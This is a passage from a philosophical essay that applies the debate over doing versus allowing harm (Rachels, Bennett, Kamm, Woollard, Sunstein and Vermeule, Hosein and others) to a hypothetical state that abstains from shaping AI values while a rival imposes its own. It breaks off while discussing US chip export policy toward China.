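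We can tell a similar story about states. Suppose two governments want a neighbouring people to become more docile. One builds docility into the AI systems its neighbours use. The other is about to do the same when it learns that a rival already has, so it drops the plan and benefits from the result. Few of us would think much better of the second government. But A abstains out of humility. To apply Rachels's method to A, we would have to compare A abstaining with A shaping the AI's values for equally decent reasons, and it is much less obvious that people would see no difference.

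The bathtub cases may not match. According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Scott Hill objects that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith could not merely let him die. Hill imagines a third man who finds the boy already drowning and kills him anyway. He thinks this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Another explanation is that the third man probably enjoys killing, since he could have inherited the same money by waiting.

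Frances Kamm proposes a different test. Suppose that killing the man in the bathroom would bring the boy back to life. Kamm thinks we could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones. If she is right, the two men differ morally even if we despise them equally. By the same reasoning, to undo its victory, B would have to accept burdens that nobody could force on A. Many readers will be less sure than Kamm about Jones, though, since he went into the bathroom to commit murder.

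Another reply uses Quinn's distinction between how strong a right is and how much blame someone deserves for violating it. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so comparing them can't show whether Smith needed a stronger one than Jones did.

Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the doctrine, raises the most general objection, which is that one pair of cases can't show whether the distinction matters in all the others. Rachels infers from his bathroom cases that it never makes a difference, but in other matched pairs it seems to make a large one. In Foot's rescue cases, for instance, it seems permissible to drive on without rescuing the sixth person but not to drive over him. Generalizing from that pair, as Rachels does from his, would lead to the opposite conclusion.

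Kagan thinks it is a mistake to assume that moral factors simply add up, each contributing the same amount wherever it appears. For instance, allowing a harm might normally provide an excuse, but not when the agent has a murderous motive. Smith and Jones would then be equally bad, but a decent agent who allowed a harm would still have an excuse that a decent agent who did the same harm would lack. Kamm defends a principle of this kind, on which a feature of an act can matter in one context but not in another.

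Bennett rejects this, because he distinguishes basic reasons from derivative ones. The fact that a plan would keep you up late is a derivative reason against it, since it matters only if you have something to do the next day. But if someone's loneliness is a basic reason for thinking one situation bad, it counts against every situation in which someone is lonely. He says he has never seen a clear account of how the difference between doing and allowing could combine with something else that lacks moral weight to produce something that has it. This disagreement matters for A, whose defence depends on the distinction counting for decent agents even if it doesn't count for villains. Bennett's rule seems too strict by the standards of common sense, on which pleasure is normally worth having for its own sake but it is doubtful that a torturer's pleasure counts in favour of torture.

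### A pair without villains

Bennett agrees with Rachels's conclusion but distrusts his method. He says we can't expect to notice every small moral difference when "the seas of wickedness are running so high". Richard Trammell, who defends the distinction, compares the bathtub cases to tasting two wines after mixing both with green persimmon juice. The mixtures could taste the same even if the wines were different.

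Bennett therefore constructed a pair of cases in which nobody is wicked. A dam upstream is about to deprive a village in southern Africa of its water. A researcher who once stayed there could pay for a well by giving up a tenth of his income until he retires, and he knows that nobody else will pay for it. In one version, he keeps his money. In the other, he is about to lose a tenth of his income, and he replaces it by claiming a trust fund that would otherwise pay for the well. Bennett asks us to vary how much the researcher would lose and how much the villagers need the water. He expects keeping the income to become disgraceful at about the same point as claiming the fund.

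Many people will probably agree, but Woollard's account offers a different explanation. If the trust fund belongs to the researcher, claiming it is like withdrawing savings whose interest has been feeding a village, and he merely allows the harm in both versions. If the fund belongs to the villagers, taking it seems worse than failing to give. Bennett avoids appealing to ownership because he thinks rights are best left out of fundamental moral philosophy, while his opponents think ownership is what makes the difference.

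### How far to trust the intuitions

All these arguments rely on our reactions to cases, and psychologists have found that these reactions can depend on the wording. In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save the 200. Another group could accept 400 deaths for certain, or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option, although it also meant that 200 people would live and 400 would die.

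Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than missing an equal gain, and that the wording changes whether an outcome seems like a loss or a missed gain. Critics of the doctrine have suggested that our intuitions about doing and allowing might come from the same habit. Killing takes away a life that someone has, while failing to rescue someone can look like withholding a gain. But both groups in the experiment were choosing between treatments, so it did not directly test doing against allowing.

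Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron came closer in 1990. They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Most people would not vaccinate their own child unless the vaccine's death rate was well below the flu's, and the reluctant ones tolerated about 5 vaccine deaths in 10,000 on average. Psychologists call this preference for harm through inaction "omission bias". It is awkward for defenders of the doctrine, who usually justify the restriction on doing harm by saying that we may not sacrifice one person for another's benefit. Here the same child would face both risks, and the vaccine would reduce the child's overall chance of dying.

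Moral judgements also affect whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing. Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that people are more likely to call behaviour doing when they think it is bad. So if people who already disapprove of A's abstention say that A "handed the world to B", their description may express that disapproval rather than give a reason for it.

Kamm replies that the doctrine does not depend on the difference between losses and missed gains. In her example, a driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for an antivenom, because a plague of poisonous snakes will soon reach the town and kill everyone without protection. The driver can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person who is blocking the road. All six people stand to lose lives they now have, yet it still seems wrong to drive on. Kamm also denies that changing the wording can change what counts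 as doing harm. She thinks the correct baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm.

Colombo points out that Kamm's baseline assumes a particular account of doing and allowing. He thinks our intuitions can be generally trustworthy even if wording affects the borderline cases. More recently, he has suggested that the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for identifying agents who are especially responsible for a harm, but is less reliable in unusual or poorly described cases. The two-state case is unusual, so our immediate reaction to it is weak evidence for either side. Experiments can show that a reaction is unstable, but we still need an argument to decide which of two conflicting reactions is right.

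### Taking the agent away

Kamm's baseline resembles tests based on whether a harm would have happened without the agent. In the simplest one, we imagine that the agent never existed. If I drown a man by pushing his head under water, he would not have drowned without me, so I do the harm. If I fail to rescue a man who is already drowning, he would have drowned anyway, so I allow the harm.

Kagan gives a counterexample to this test. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The elder refuses, and the younger starves. Had the elder never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well. The test therefore implies that the elder killed his brother, when he clearly only let him die.

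A is in much the same position as the king. If A had never existed, B might have had no rival to outbuild, and its engineers might never have read the research that A's universities published. B's values might then never have prevailed, so under the test A would count as having brought about B's victory. But that result would depend on A's whole history and not on its decision to abstain. It would also treat A's mere existence like deliberate help for B's programme. And probably no one could say what the world would look like if a major power had never existed.

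Alan Donagan proposed a narrower test, under which an agent allows an outcome if it would have happened even had the agent been unable to act at the relevant moment. The king's brother would still have starved if the king had been asleep, so the king allows the death. B's values would still have prevailed if a disputed election had paralysed A's government, so A allows them to prevail. A's own values would not have prevailed without action, so shaping the AI's values would count as doing.

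This fits the two-state case, but a sleeping state is harder to imagine than a sleeping king, because its agencies go on enforcing old laws while its politicians argue. Suppose A already had AI rules that would have stopped B. If the rules expire after two years unless parliament renews them, a paralysed government would lose them, so letting them lapse would count as allowing. If they continue until parliament repeals them, repealing them would count as doing. It is hard to believe that an expiry clause could matter so much. A similar problem arises when somebody else is ready to do the same harm, as in Frances Howard-Snyder's example of a second assassin.

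Kagan considers asking instead whether the harm would have happened if the agent had reacted differently. But this test removes the distinction between doing and allowing. If I watch Maude drown, she would have lived had I reacted by saving her, so even letting her drown would count as doing harm.

Bennett has a further objection, which applies even when a test draws the line in the right place. We learn nothing about my conduct from a harm that happens when I don't exist or can't act, but we do learn something from a harm I could have prevented. He thinks only confusion could make these two situations look alike. So the fact that A would be innocent in a world where it never had a choice doesn't show that it is innocent when it has one.

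### Counting what the agent could have done

Bennett's own test compares what an agent did with everything else the agent could have done. Suppose a vehicle is standing on a slope above a cliff. If John pushes it over, he did one of the few things that would have destroyed it, since almost anything else would have left it safe. Now suppose it is already rolling and John could stop it by putting a rock in its path. If he doesn't, almost anything he does instead will have the same result. On Bennett's test, an agent allows an outcome if most of the ways he could have behaved would have led to it, and brings it about if most would not. (He prefers to speak of negative and positive "instrumentality", because he finds the ordinary words too loose.)

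Bennett compares equally specific movements, because there are infinitely many ways to move and we can't simply count them. For each kick that would send the rock into the vehicle's path, many similar kicks would miss, and countless other movements, such as waving or sitting down, have nothing to do with the rock. So only a tiny share of the possible movements would save the vehicle.

A state has no body, so we would have to count its policies. Most of what A's government could do in a given year, from building railways to reforming pensions, would not stop B, so A seems to allow B's victory. But Bennett notes in *Negation and Abstention* that an agent with extraordinary powers might have many more options than we first considered. Suppose A owns most of the world's chips and data centres, and nearly any AI policy it adopted would displace B's values. If we count only AI policies, B wins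 only if A does not intervene, so A would bring about B's victory by doing nothing. If the policies divide about evenly, the test gives no answer.

Quinn used two cases to argue that Bennett's test misclassifies inaction. In the first, Henry is in a room full of metallic dust. If he keeps perfectly still, the dust will settle, close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, but any movement will prevent this. On Bennett's test, Henry brings about Bill's death by keeping still. In the second, any movement will trigger a motion detector and kill Bill. Most of Henry's options are now fatal, so on Bennett's test he only allows Bill to die if he waves an arm. Both results seem backwards. Quinn adds that Henry may keep still in the dusty room if that is the only way to save five people, but may not wave his arm to save five when the motion detector is on.

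Bennett stands by his verdicts and suggests that we associate stillness with allowing because keeping still is rarely the only way to get a result. If Henry wants the explosion and has to strain to keep still, he does seem to bring it about. In another of Bennett's examples, an agent finds himself sitting on a patient's chest and suffocates her by staying there. These examples weaken the idea that nobody can do harm by keeping still, but they don't justify his verdict about waving an arm. A dominant A that had to veto one AI bill after another to stay out might resemble the straining Henry. If A simply had no AI policy, most people would still say that it allowed B to win.

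Bennett thinks it is obvious that if my conduct leads to a disaster, the number of other things I could have done with the same result can't reduce my blame. Woollard is less convinced, because a requirement to move in one specific way puts my body at somebody else's disposal, while a requirement to avoid one specific movement leaves me almost entirely free. Bennett concedes that his conclusion might be less compelling if we measured the possibilities differently. That concession matters for states, because their options can't be measured by bodily movements.

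### How hard the harm was to avoid

Bennett thinks the distinction has no weight in itself, but seems to because harms we allow are usually harder to avoid than harms we do. A rule requiring us to do something leaves few ways of complying, all of which may be burdensome, while a rule forbidding something leaves so many that one of them is probably easy. He compares this to the difference between being banished to Liechtenstein and being banished from it. He thinks doing harm and allowing it are equally blameworthy when avoiding them would be equally burdensome.

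Bennett thinks we may give extra weight to our own interests and to those of people close to us, which keeps the neutrality thesis from implying that everyone who fails to give to charity is a murderer. A government could say something similar about its citizens. But the same allowance has to apply to doing harm. If A may let B's values prevail because stopping them would cost a tenth of its budget, then A may also impose its own values when refraining would cost as much, provided the harm is no greater. Woollard concludes more generally in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* that without the distinction, morality is either much more demanding or much more permissive than we suppose.

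Bennett accepts that an intolerable result would refute his thesis. The usual candidate is that a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to provide organs for five others, which seems to follow if killing is no worse than letting die. Bennett replies that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. This is also a choice between killing one and letting five die, yet we judge it differently, so something else must explain our horror at the surgeon. His reply shows that the distinction between killing and letting die is not the whole explanation, but it may still be part of it.

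A powerful state has more to fear from Bennett's emphasis on the burden of preventing harm than from his test. A small country has a good excuse if it could hold back B's values only by bankrupting itself, but a country that could do so with a clause in its purchasing contracts has almost none. On Bennett's view, A would be no less to blame if other countries could also have stopped B. He imagines ten people who each control a switch on a circuit that will cause an atrocity unless at least one of them opens it. If nobody does, he thinks each of them is fully answerable. He is also inclined to think that another person's free choice does not reduce our responsibility for a harm we could have stopped, but someone could accept the neutrality thesis without accepting this.

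A humble state will reply that it objects to stopping B because that would mean imposing its own values, not because of the money. Bennett's idea of cost covers this objection, because he counts it as a cost if every way of carrying out a task is morally objectionable. But a powerful state has more ways of carrying out the task than a weak one, and is more likely to be able to offer people a choice of models instead of imposing its own values.

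## The view that states cannot shelter behind the distinction

Bennett's argument covers everyone, so accepting it means giving up the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which most people rely on in private life. A narrower argument, influential among legal scholars, holds that individuals can rely on this distinction but governments cannot. A passer-by who watches a stranger's barn burn down can at least say that he didn't start the fire. That reply is weaker coming from a government that never set up a fire brigade, because having no fire brigade was its policy. By this reasoning, State A also has a policy on AI values, which is to leave them to others, and it must defend that policy like any other.

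### Two packages of criminal law

An influential version of the argument comes from a debate about the death penalty. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, the law professors Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) asked what would follow if executions deterred murder. Their main figure came from a study of 3,054 US counties between 1977 and 1996, which estimated that each execution prevented eighteen murders on average. Other studies they cited estimated fourteen or five. They assumed for the sake of argument that the evidence was sound, to isolate the moral question.

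Empirical critics rejected the evidence for deterrence. Richard Berk reanalysed the data behind one of the lower estimates and found that the deterrent effect became much weaker once he left out Texas. John Donohue and Justin Wolfers criticised the whole group of studies, and the law professor Carol Steiker, in *No, capital punishment is not morally required*, thought they had given powerful reasons not to base any policy on these studies. The moral argument can still hold because, like the two-state case, it rests on a stipulation. It concerns only what a government should do if executions save lives.

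Suppose a government can choose between two packages of policies for reducing murder. One contains prison sentences, life without parole and programmes to stop released prisoners from offending again. The other adds capital punishment. If executions deter murder, choosing the package without them ensures that more people die. The government can't avoid the choice, because some criminal law will be in force whatever it does. Leaving its predecessors' statutes in place is also a choice. Sunstein and Vermeule conclude that a government can choose only which action to take, not whether to act.

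They base this on the premise that governments, unlike individuals, always have to choose among "possible policies for regulating third parties". If the law lets employers dismiss workers who refuse sexual advances, it has given the employers an entitlement. If a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a homeowner's air, it has given the factory a right to pollute. In both cases the state decided who was entitled to what, even though somebody might say it did nothing.

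Sunstein and Vermeule's most vivid example is an absolute monarch who defines murder, sets the limits of self-defence and fixes the prison terms. When her subjects kill one another, she declines to "intervene" and claims to be as free as any private person to stay out of it. They find this farcical, because her rules already affect how often people kill. She may still refuse to execute anyone, but she needs a reason other than not wanting to intervene.

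They also argue that the distinction would not matter for governments even if we could draw it. They consider three reasons for treating an individual's omissions more leniently than her acts. People who harm others usually have worse characters than people who fail to help; a general duty to help would restrict everyone's freedom; and a legal system could hardly trace the results of every failure to help. None of these reasons seems to apply well to governments. A policy may be bad whatever the character of the minister behind it, and officials don't lose freedom when citizens ask them to act against domestic violence. Few people would accept a government's excuse that it had merely failed to prevent a famine.

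Sunstein and Vermeule suspect that we overlook the victims of weak deterrence because nobody can name them in advance, whereas we know whom the state executes. The same could be true of AI. If A wrote values into the models used in its schools, angry parents would appear on television within a week. Nobody can yet identify the people who would eventually live under B's values, and a government that hears no complaints could easily conclude that there are no victims.

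Still, Sunstein and Vermeule admit that rejecting the distinction only begins the analysis. A large road-building project will predictably kill some of the workers, and a government may go ahead because of the benefits. They also discuss the rule that a court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt about the defendant's guilt. It is simpler to defend this rule by saying that wrongful convictions do more damage than by calling a wrongful conviction an act and a wrongful acquittal an omission.

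A can defend its abstention in the same way. It might argue that a state's mistakes are unusually hard to correct once they are built into the systems that teach its citizens to think, so a firm rule against state-chosen values is safer than trusting each government to choose well. A can make this argument while admitting that abstention is a policy. But B's mistakes would be just as hard to correct, and A would have to explain why its rule is still worth keeping when B has no such rule.

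### Rights that cost money

Sunstein had already attacked the distinction in *The Cost of Rights* (1999), written with the political theorist Stephen Holmes. As the philosopher Adam Hosein reconstructs their argument in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, a state must act and spend money even to respect rights that seem to require only leaving people alone. To avoid imprisoning innocent people, it needs rules for arrests and trials, inspectors who check that officials follow them, and somebody with the power to compel those who don't. Preventing guards from degrading prisoners also takes supervision. Protecting people from criminals takes police officers and money too, so Holmes and Sunstein conclude that we can't separate the duty to respect rights from the duty to protect people by saying that the first requires only restraint.

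Where AI is already widely used, a state has to act to avoid imposing values through it. It has to test the models its schools and offices use, read the contracts, and overrule agencies that want to promote a favourite cause. The American rules on "unbiased" AI, for instance, came with contract terms and a list of questions for vendors.

Hosein accepts all this but thinks it only undermines the distinction between acts and omissions. Suppose you accidentally drive onto the pavement and are about to hit a pedestrian. To avoid killing him you have to turn the wheel, and perhaps wreck your car against a wall. If you don't, you kill him, and that is no less bad because avoiding it required an action. Similarly, a state that imprisons an innocent woman does something terrible to her, however expensive it would have been to prevent, whereas a state that fails to stop a burglar from robbing her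 doesn't rob her itself. Holmes and Sunstein's argument therefore doesn't refute A's claim that it only allowed B's values to prevail, because that claim never depended on A being inactive.

Hosein makes a similar reply to the argument from two packages. The government is active under both packages, but it kills people under only one. More people would die under the other, but the government wouldn't have killed them, just as a driver who refuses to run over one person to save five others from drowning doesn't kill the five.

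I think this works better for murder than for pollution or harassment, one might object, because the law plays a different part in each.

When a court lets a factory pollute, it settles what the factory and its neighbours are entitled to, and it seems natural to say that the court took something from the neighbours. A mild sentence for murder, by contrast, doesn't give the murderer any right to kill. Hosein notes that many people think property rights depend on state decisions, while rights against bodily harm exist whatever the law says. AI involves both kinds of right. A developer's power to keep its training methods secret or enforce its terms of service comes from the law. A user's claim not to have her beliefs manipulated looks more like her claim to her own body, and she keeps it even if the state fails to protect it.

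### What public office requires

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that officials' role obliges them to "dirty their hands" by making hard choices, for the sake of a greater public good, that would be wrong for a private individual. On Hosein's reading, this means a state should weigh harms and benefits equally. A health minister deciding whether to close a small hospital and fund vaccinations has to consider both the patients who would lose their hospital and the children who would otherwise catch measles. She can't ignore the children just because she didn't infect them. Sunstein and Vermeule write in the spirit of Goodin's book, though they note that he says little about acts and omissions in particular.

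David Enoch made a related argument in his 2007 paper *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*. He mainly challenged the distinction between harm an agent intends, as an end or a means, and harm the agent merely foresees as a side effect. In *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice* (2008), he extended the argument to doing and allowing. There he leaves open whether either distinction matters for individuals, but denies that either matters in itself when a state makes policy.

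One of Enoch's reasons is that a state's intentions are artificial. They emerge from votes, compromises, strategic alliances and majority rules, and often no one involved has the intention that we ascribe to the state as a whole. Enoch is willing to grant that states literally have intentions, but he finds it hard to believe that anything so artificial could determine whether a policy is permissible.

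His other reason concerns responsibility. Perhaps a private person may settle for having a good will and "let the chips fall where they may", but a legislator may not. A doctor might be entitled to give her patient a scarce drug without thinking about the patients who will need it tomorrow. A state committee that writes the rules for allocating the drug has to think about them, and it can't excuse itself by saying that it merely foresaw their deaths. The underlying thought is that a person would have no life of her own if she had to answer for everything she could foresee, whereas a state has no private life to protect.

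Enoch thinks the point about responsibility applies directly to doing and allowing, since a committee that says it only allowed tomorrow's patients to die is making much the same excuse. He adds that if the committee gives the drug to Olga and not to Peter, it hasn't killed Peter, but it isn't clear that it has saved Olga either. Her physician did that, and perhaps the committee only allowed it. If the law mainly acts by allowing other people to act, then nearly everything it does counts as allowing, and we can't use the distinction to tell good laws from bad ones.

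This seems too hasty in the case of AI. A state that lets developers choose a model's values can say that it merely allowed their choice, but one that requires models to uphold "core socialist values", as China does, can hardly say the same. Enoch concedes that the distinction has some content when applied to the law, but he objects to giving it moral weight.

The argument about responsibility also has a gap, because a duty to consider every foreseeable effect doesn't require giving every effect equal weight. The committee has to consider future patients, but that doesn't mean it may kill a current patient and use his organs to save them. In the drug example, the committee harms nobody whichever patient it chooses, so the example can't show that harming is no worse than failing to help.

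Enoch's doubts about intentions are more troubling for A. On Quinn's account, it matters whether a government leaves B's models alone out of humility or because it wants them to make journalists docile. If Enoch is right, this difference in motive doesn't affect whether the policy is permissible, and only gives us reason to think worse of the people who want docile journalists. A's humility would then be a possible reason for abstaining, to be judged on its merits, but it wouldn't excuse the result by showing good will.

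### A police officer at the wheel

Hosein's positive case for applying the distinction to states begins with Driver, a version of Foot's case in which we may not run over a man stuck on the road to save five people from drowning. Hosein then makes the driver an on-duty police officer or firefighter. She acts for the state and saving lives is her job, but it still seems wrong for her to run the man over. States act through people like her, so he thinks we should assume that the distinction applies to states until somebody shows otherwise.

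A critic could reply that the officer only carries out policy, while Sunstein and Vermeule are concerned with the people who make it. But suppose a legislature instructs all emergency drivers to run over one person whenever this would save five. Few of us would find the instruction more acceptable than the officer's own decision to drive on, even though the legislature has considered the whole country and chosen between two packages of traffic law.

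Critics can give a better reply by appealing to the state's special duty to protect its citizens. The officer owes the drowning people more than a stranger does, and perhaps this makes failing to save them as bad as killing them. Hosein thinks Sunstein and Vermeule conflate two claims. Almost everyone agrees that states have some duty to protect people, but the claim that this duty weighs as much as the duty not to harm them is much more controversial.

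He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. A father poisoned his eight-year-old son with Halloween candy to collect life insurance. Moore imagines that the mother had no part in the poisoning but withheld an antidote so that she could collect on a policy of her own. Both parents had a special duty to protect the boy, and both are deeply responsible for his death, but Moore thinks the father is more blameworthy. Readers who saw no difference between Rachels's two men in the bathroom may not see one here.

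Hosein also gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on that reaction. A bodyguard fails in her duty if she lets somebody punch her client, and also if she punches him herself. A duty to protect someone therefore strengthens both the reasons for helping him and the reasons against harming him. Hosein concludes that the state's special duties don't change the balance between these reasons.

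A state's special duty to protect its citizens doesn't abolish the difference between doing and allowing, but it could make the difference easier to outweigh when many people are at risk. Whether it does depends on how the duty combines with other reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that the reason not to kill a stranger has a weight of 10 and the reason to save one has a weight of 1, so that killing one person is justified only if it saves more than ten. If a special duty multiplies both weights by five, they become 50 and 5, and killing one must still save more than ten. But if the duty adds 5 to each weight, they become 15 and 6, and saving three people is enough, because 18 is more than 15. Killing one person to save one would be wrong in either case.

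Hosein also considers cases where a state owes protection to one person but not to another. He argues that nobody can acquire a duty to do something that would violate a third person's right not to be harmed. If I accept theatre tickets from someone in return for your iPod, I don't acquire a duty to hand it over, because it isn't mine to give. Similarly, adopting a child gives parents no extra licence to harm other children, and the police may not kill a bystander to protect a witness.

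A therefore couldn't justify imposing its values on foreigners by saying it had to protect its own citizens from B's values. It could keep B's models out of its schools, since this imposes nothing on anybody abroad. Its duty to its citizens would also count against imposing its own values on its citizens. This argument assumes that imposing values is the kind of harm the distinction covers, which is open to question because Hosein applies the distinction only to certain interests, such as those in life and bodily integrity.

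### How people judge those in charge

When duties to protect compete with duties not to harm, Hosein thinks the best we can do is consult people's considered judgements. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments on how such judgements change with a person's role. Participants read short stories in which one person harmed another, and judged both a harmful act, such as lying, and an equivalent omission, such as deliberately withholding the truth. The stories varied in whether the two people were close, such as friends, or strangers, and in whether the person who did the harm was the other's superior or equal.

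Participants judged the act worse than the omission, but the gap was smaller when the role carried more responsibility. Haidt and Baron suggest that people judging someone in a highly responsible role look more at outcomes and less at whether the person broke a prohibition. This roughly fits Sunstein and Vermeule's view, although the remaining gap suggests that authority weakens the distinction without removing it.

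A later experiment comes closer to the case of a government that leaves decisions to others. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, recruited 209 people online and told them about a company that installs a cheaper spare part. Depending on the version, the part increases or reduces emissions, and either the manager or the technician makes the decision. Participants rated on seven-point scales how far each had caused the result and how much blame or praise each deserved.

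When the part harmed the environment, the manager got more blame than the technician, even if the technician had made the decision. Letting the technician decide didn't reduce the manager's blame. It did raise the technician's rating for having caused the harm, so that the two causal ratings no longer differed significantly. Unequal causal responsibility therefore can't fully explain the unequal blame. Willemsen and colleagues attribute the difference in blame to the manager's role. When emissions fell, however, the technician got more praise than the manager.

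A government that lets its own companies choose AI values is like the manager, because it hands over the decision but keeps its authority. It should probably expect the public to blame it for the results. The comparison is weaker for a foreign rival, because the government has no authority over it as the manager does over the technician. The participants also weren't judging a decision made out of humility, because the characters say that they don't care about the environment.

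### Purposes and punishments

Steiker, who opposes capital punishment, accepts that governments are a distinctive kind of moral agent, but objects that Sunstein and Vermeule carry this idea too easily from regulation, where governments often trade one risk against another, to criminal justice. A state that deters murder inadequately causes deaths knowingly or recklessly at worst, whereas a state that executes somebody kills on purpose. Sunstein and Vermeule can treat these as equivalent only by giving up the distinction between purposeful and knowing wrongdoing, as well as the one between acts and omissions.

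Sunstein and Vermeule say that voters, legislators, administrators and judges all contribute to a state's policy, so the idea of intention becomes too weak to matter much morally. This is close to Enoch's view. But their claim is easier to believe about a speed limit than about an execution, where a warrant names the person who is to die.

Steiker also argues that an execution is a punishment, and a punishment can be unjust in ways that other killings are not. She thinks that without limits on how a state may treat people, Sunstein and Vermeule's argument could require a government to punish offenders' innocent relatives if that would deter enough crime. *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply to Sunstein and Vermeule, also objects that their logic would justify other injustices by the state. Sunstein and Vermeule answer part of this worry by pointing out that most philosophers who believe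 in strict prohibitions allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and that saving eighteen lives by taking one is probably near the threshold for many of them. *No, capital punishment is not morally required* denies that accepting such a threshold commits anyone to capital punishment, even if executions deter murder.

Steiker's objection only partly defends A. Writing rules for AI companies is regulation, and she accepts that a government can't disclaim responsibility for the risks its regulation leaves in place. But some ways of shaping AI values are purposeful in her sense. A would be aiming at what children believe if it required AI tutors to teach them to revere its constitution, but not if it required the tutors' makers to disclose whose values they built in. A government could adopt the disclosure rule without doing anything that resembles B's conduct.

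The worry about where the argument leads also applies to AI. If a state may impose values whenever this prevents a rival from imposing more, it could justify indoctrinating its own citizens as a defence against foreign indoctrination. Anyone alarmed by this needs some limit on what states may do to people, and the distinction between doing and allowing is one way to set one.

### Companies at home and a rival abroad

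Sunstein and Vermeule's premise is about "regulating third parties", and A clearly regulates its own companies. Suppose A gives them research grants, enforces their contracts and approves their power stations, but sets no rules about their models' values. Another package might include the same policies plus a rule that every school must be able to choose between models with different values. A has chosen one of these packages even if its parliament has never debated the matter. If its ministers say they would rather not intervene in the private market, they sound rather like the monarch, because A's laws already help to determine which companies succeed and what those companies may do to their users.

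It doesn't follow that A is the author of whatever values its companies choose. Hosein argues that a state doesn't authorize an action merely by failing to prohibit it, especially if it holds back to respect people's rights. A state with a free press, for example, is responsible for having one and for some of the harm the press predictably causes, but the state doesn't impose every opinion that newspapers print. If A leaves AI values to companies for similar reasons, it is responsible for that arrangement and should make sure that people have real alternatives. The comparison with newspapers is much less reassuring if a single company supplies every school.

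A's relation to B is different, because A didn't write B's laws and has no courts or tax inspectors there. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that a government is not a bystander to murder, since murderers make their decisions partly in light of its criminal policy. B's leaders may pay close attention to A's plans, but as a competitor's plans rather than as rules they have to obey. If the monarch hears that people in the next kingdom are killing one another and says it isn't her place to intervene, she may be wrong, and probably is if she could easily stop the killing. But her answer makes sense, because she has no authority there.

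The two-state case involves both situations, because B's values also prevail inside A. A decides what its schools may buy, what foreign companies may sell there and what those companies must disclose, so the premise applies in full when a school in A adopts an AI tutor with B's values. When a clinic in a third country adopts a medical system with B's values, A usually has no authority over the clinic or its supplier. A's citizens can therefore complain that their government chose the rules under which B's values reached them. The clinic's patients would need to show that A owed them protection for some other reason.

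The premise could be widened to say that A always has some foreign policy, just as it always has some criminal law, but without the reference to regulation it would no longer distinguish governments from anyone else. Sunstein and Vermeule suggest something like this wider premise in a footnote about pacifists, who are right that wars kill civilians but have to admit that refusing to fight often leads to deaths too. A private person also has to spend her afternoon somehow, and if she reads a novel she has chosen not to work at a food bank. If an unavoidable choice were enough to erase the distinction between doing and allowing, it would erase it for her as well, and we would be back with Bennett's view. The special argument about states depends on their authority over other people, so it loses force where that authority ends.

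The argument implies that A can't tell its own citizens it had no policy, but even within A's borders it doesn't imply that A should build its own values into AI. Sunstein and Vermeule limit it to cases where the state reduces the number of lives lost by taking a life. The equivalent here would be A preventing a larger or worse imposition of values by imposing values on some people. The two-state case gives A no such justification, because A's values need not be any better than B's.

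### Whether anything belongs to a state

Woollard's defence of the distinction raises a further difficulty for states. She argues that people may allow some harms because their bodies and property would not really belong to them if everyone else's needs came first. A government holds its treasury, its army and its lawmaking powers for its citizens. If they ask it to use those powers to protect them from B's models, it can't object that they are intruding on something that belongs to it.

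But a state gets its money and soldiers from people, who do have bodies and belongings. If A had to prevent every harm it could anywhere in the world, the burden would fall on its taxpayers and conscripts. Sunstein and Vermeule are right that an official loses no freedom when she has to enforce a law, but somebody pays for the enforcement. A state can therefore derive a permission to allow harm from the citizens whose resources it would have to spend.

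The permission a state borrows from its citizens is narrower than a person's own. A trustee who manages a family's savings may refuse to give them to strangers because they aren't hers, but she may not let a thief keep them just because she dislikes going to court. Similarly, A may tell people abroad that freeing them from B's systems would burden its citizens too much, but this doesn't explain why it left those citizens unprotected. Even abroad, the excuse is poor if the necessary rule would hardly burden A's citizens, since they would then have a duty to help.

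But A abstained out of humility, not because of the expense, and it matters whose humility it was. If a few ministers feel uncomfortable about choosing values for other people, they are like the trustee who dislikes going to court. The citizens who end up under B's values didn't appoint them to keep their own consciences clear, however admirable their scruples may be in private life. If the citizens have argued about the question, understood that B's values may prevail, and decided that they don't want any government of theirs to settle such matters, then a government that abstains is carrying out their decision. It can defend abstaining to the citizens who took part in that decision, but less well to the children who will grow up with the result.

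## The view that the abstaining state is not a bystander

State A, as described so far, never put an obstacle in B's way, so it had none to remove, and it never sold B anything. Few countries that could shape transformative AI would be in that position. A country becomes a leading AI power by making chips, training models and publishing research, and it has usually tried to keep some of these from its rivals while letting them have others. When it steps back, it may be removing barriers it built, or leaving others to live with the effects of what it made.

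The fourth position starts from this history. Someone who holds it can accept that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, for governments as much as for passers-by. But they deny that A's latest decision to hold back is enough to show that it merely allowed B's victory.

### What the leading powers have given each other

The United States and China have each helped the other's AI industry while trying to stay ahead of it. Training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and the best come from American designers such as Nvidia. The US government has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, President Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is powerful, though no longer Nvidia's best chip.

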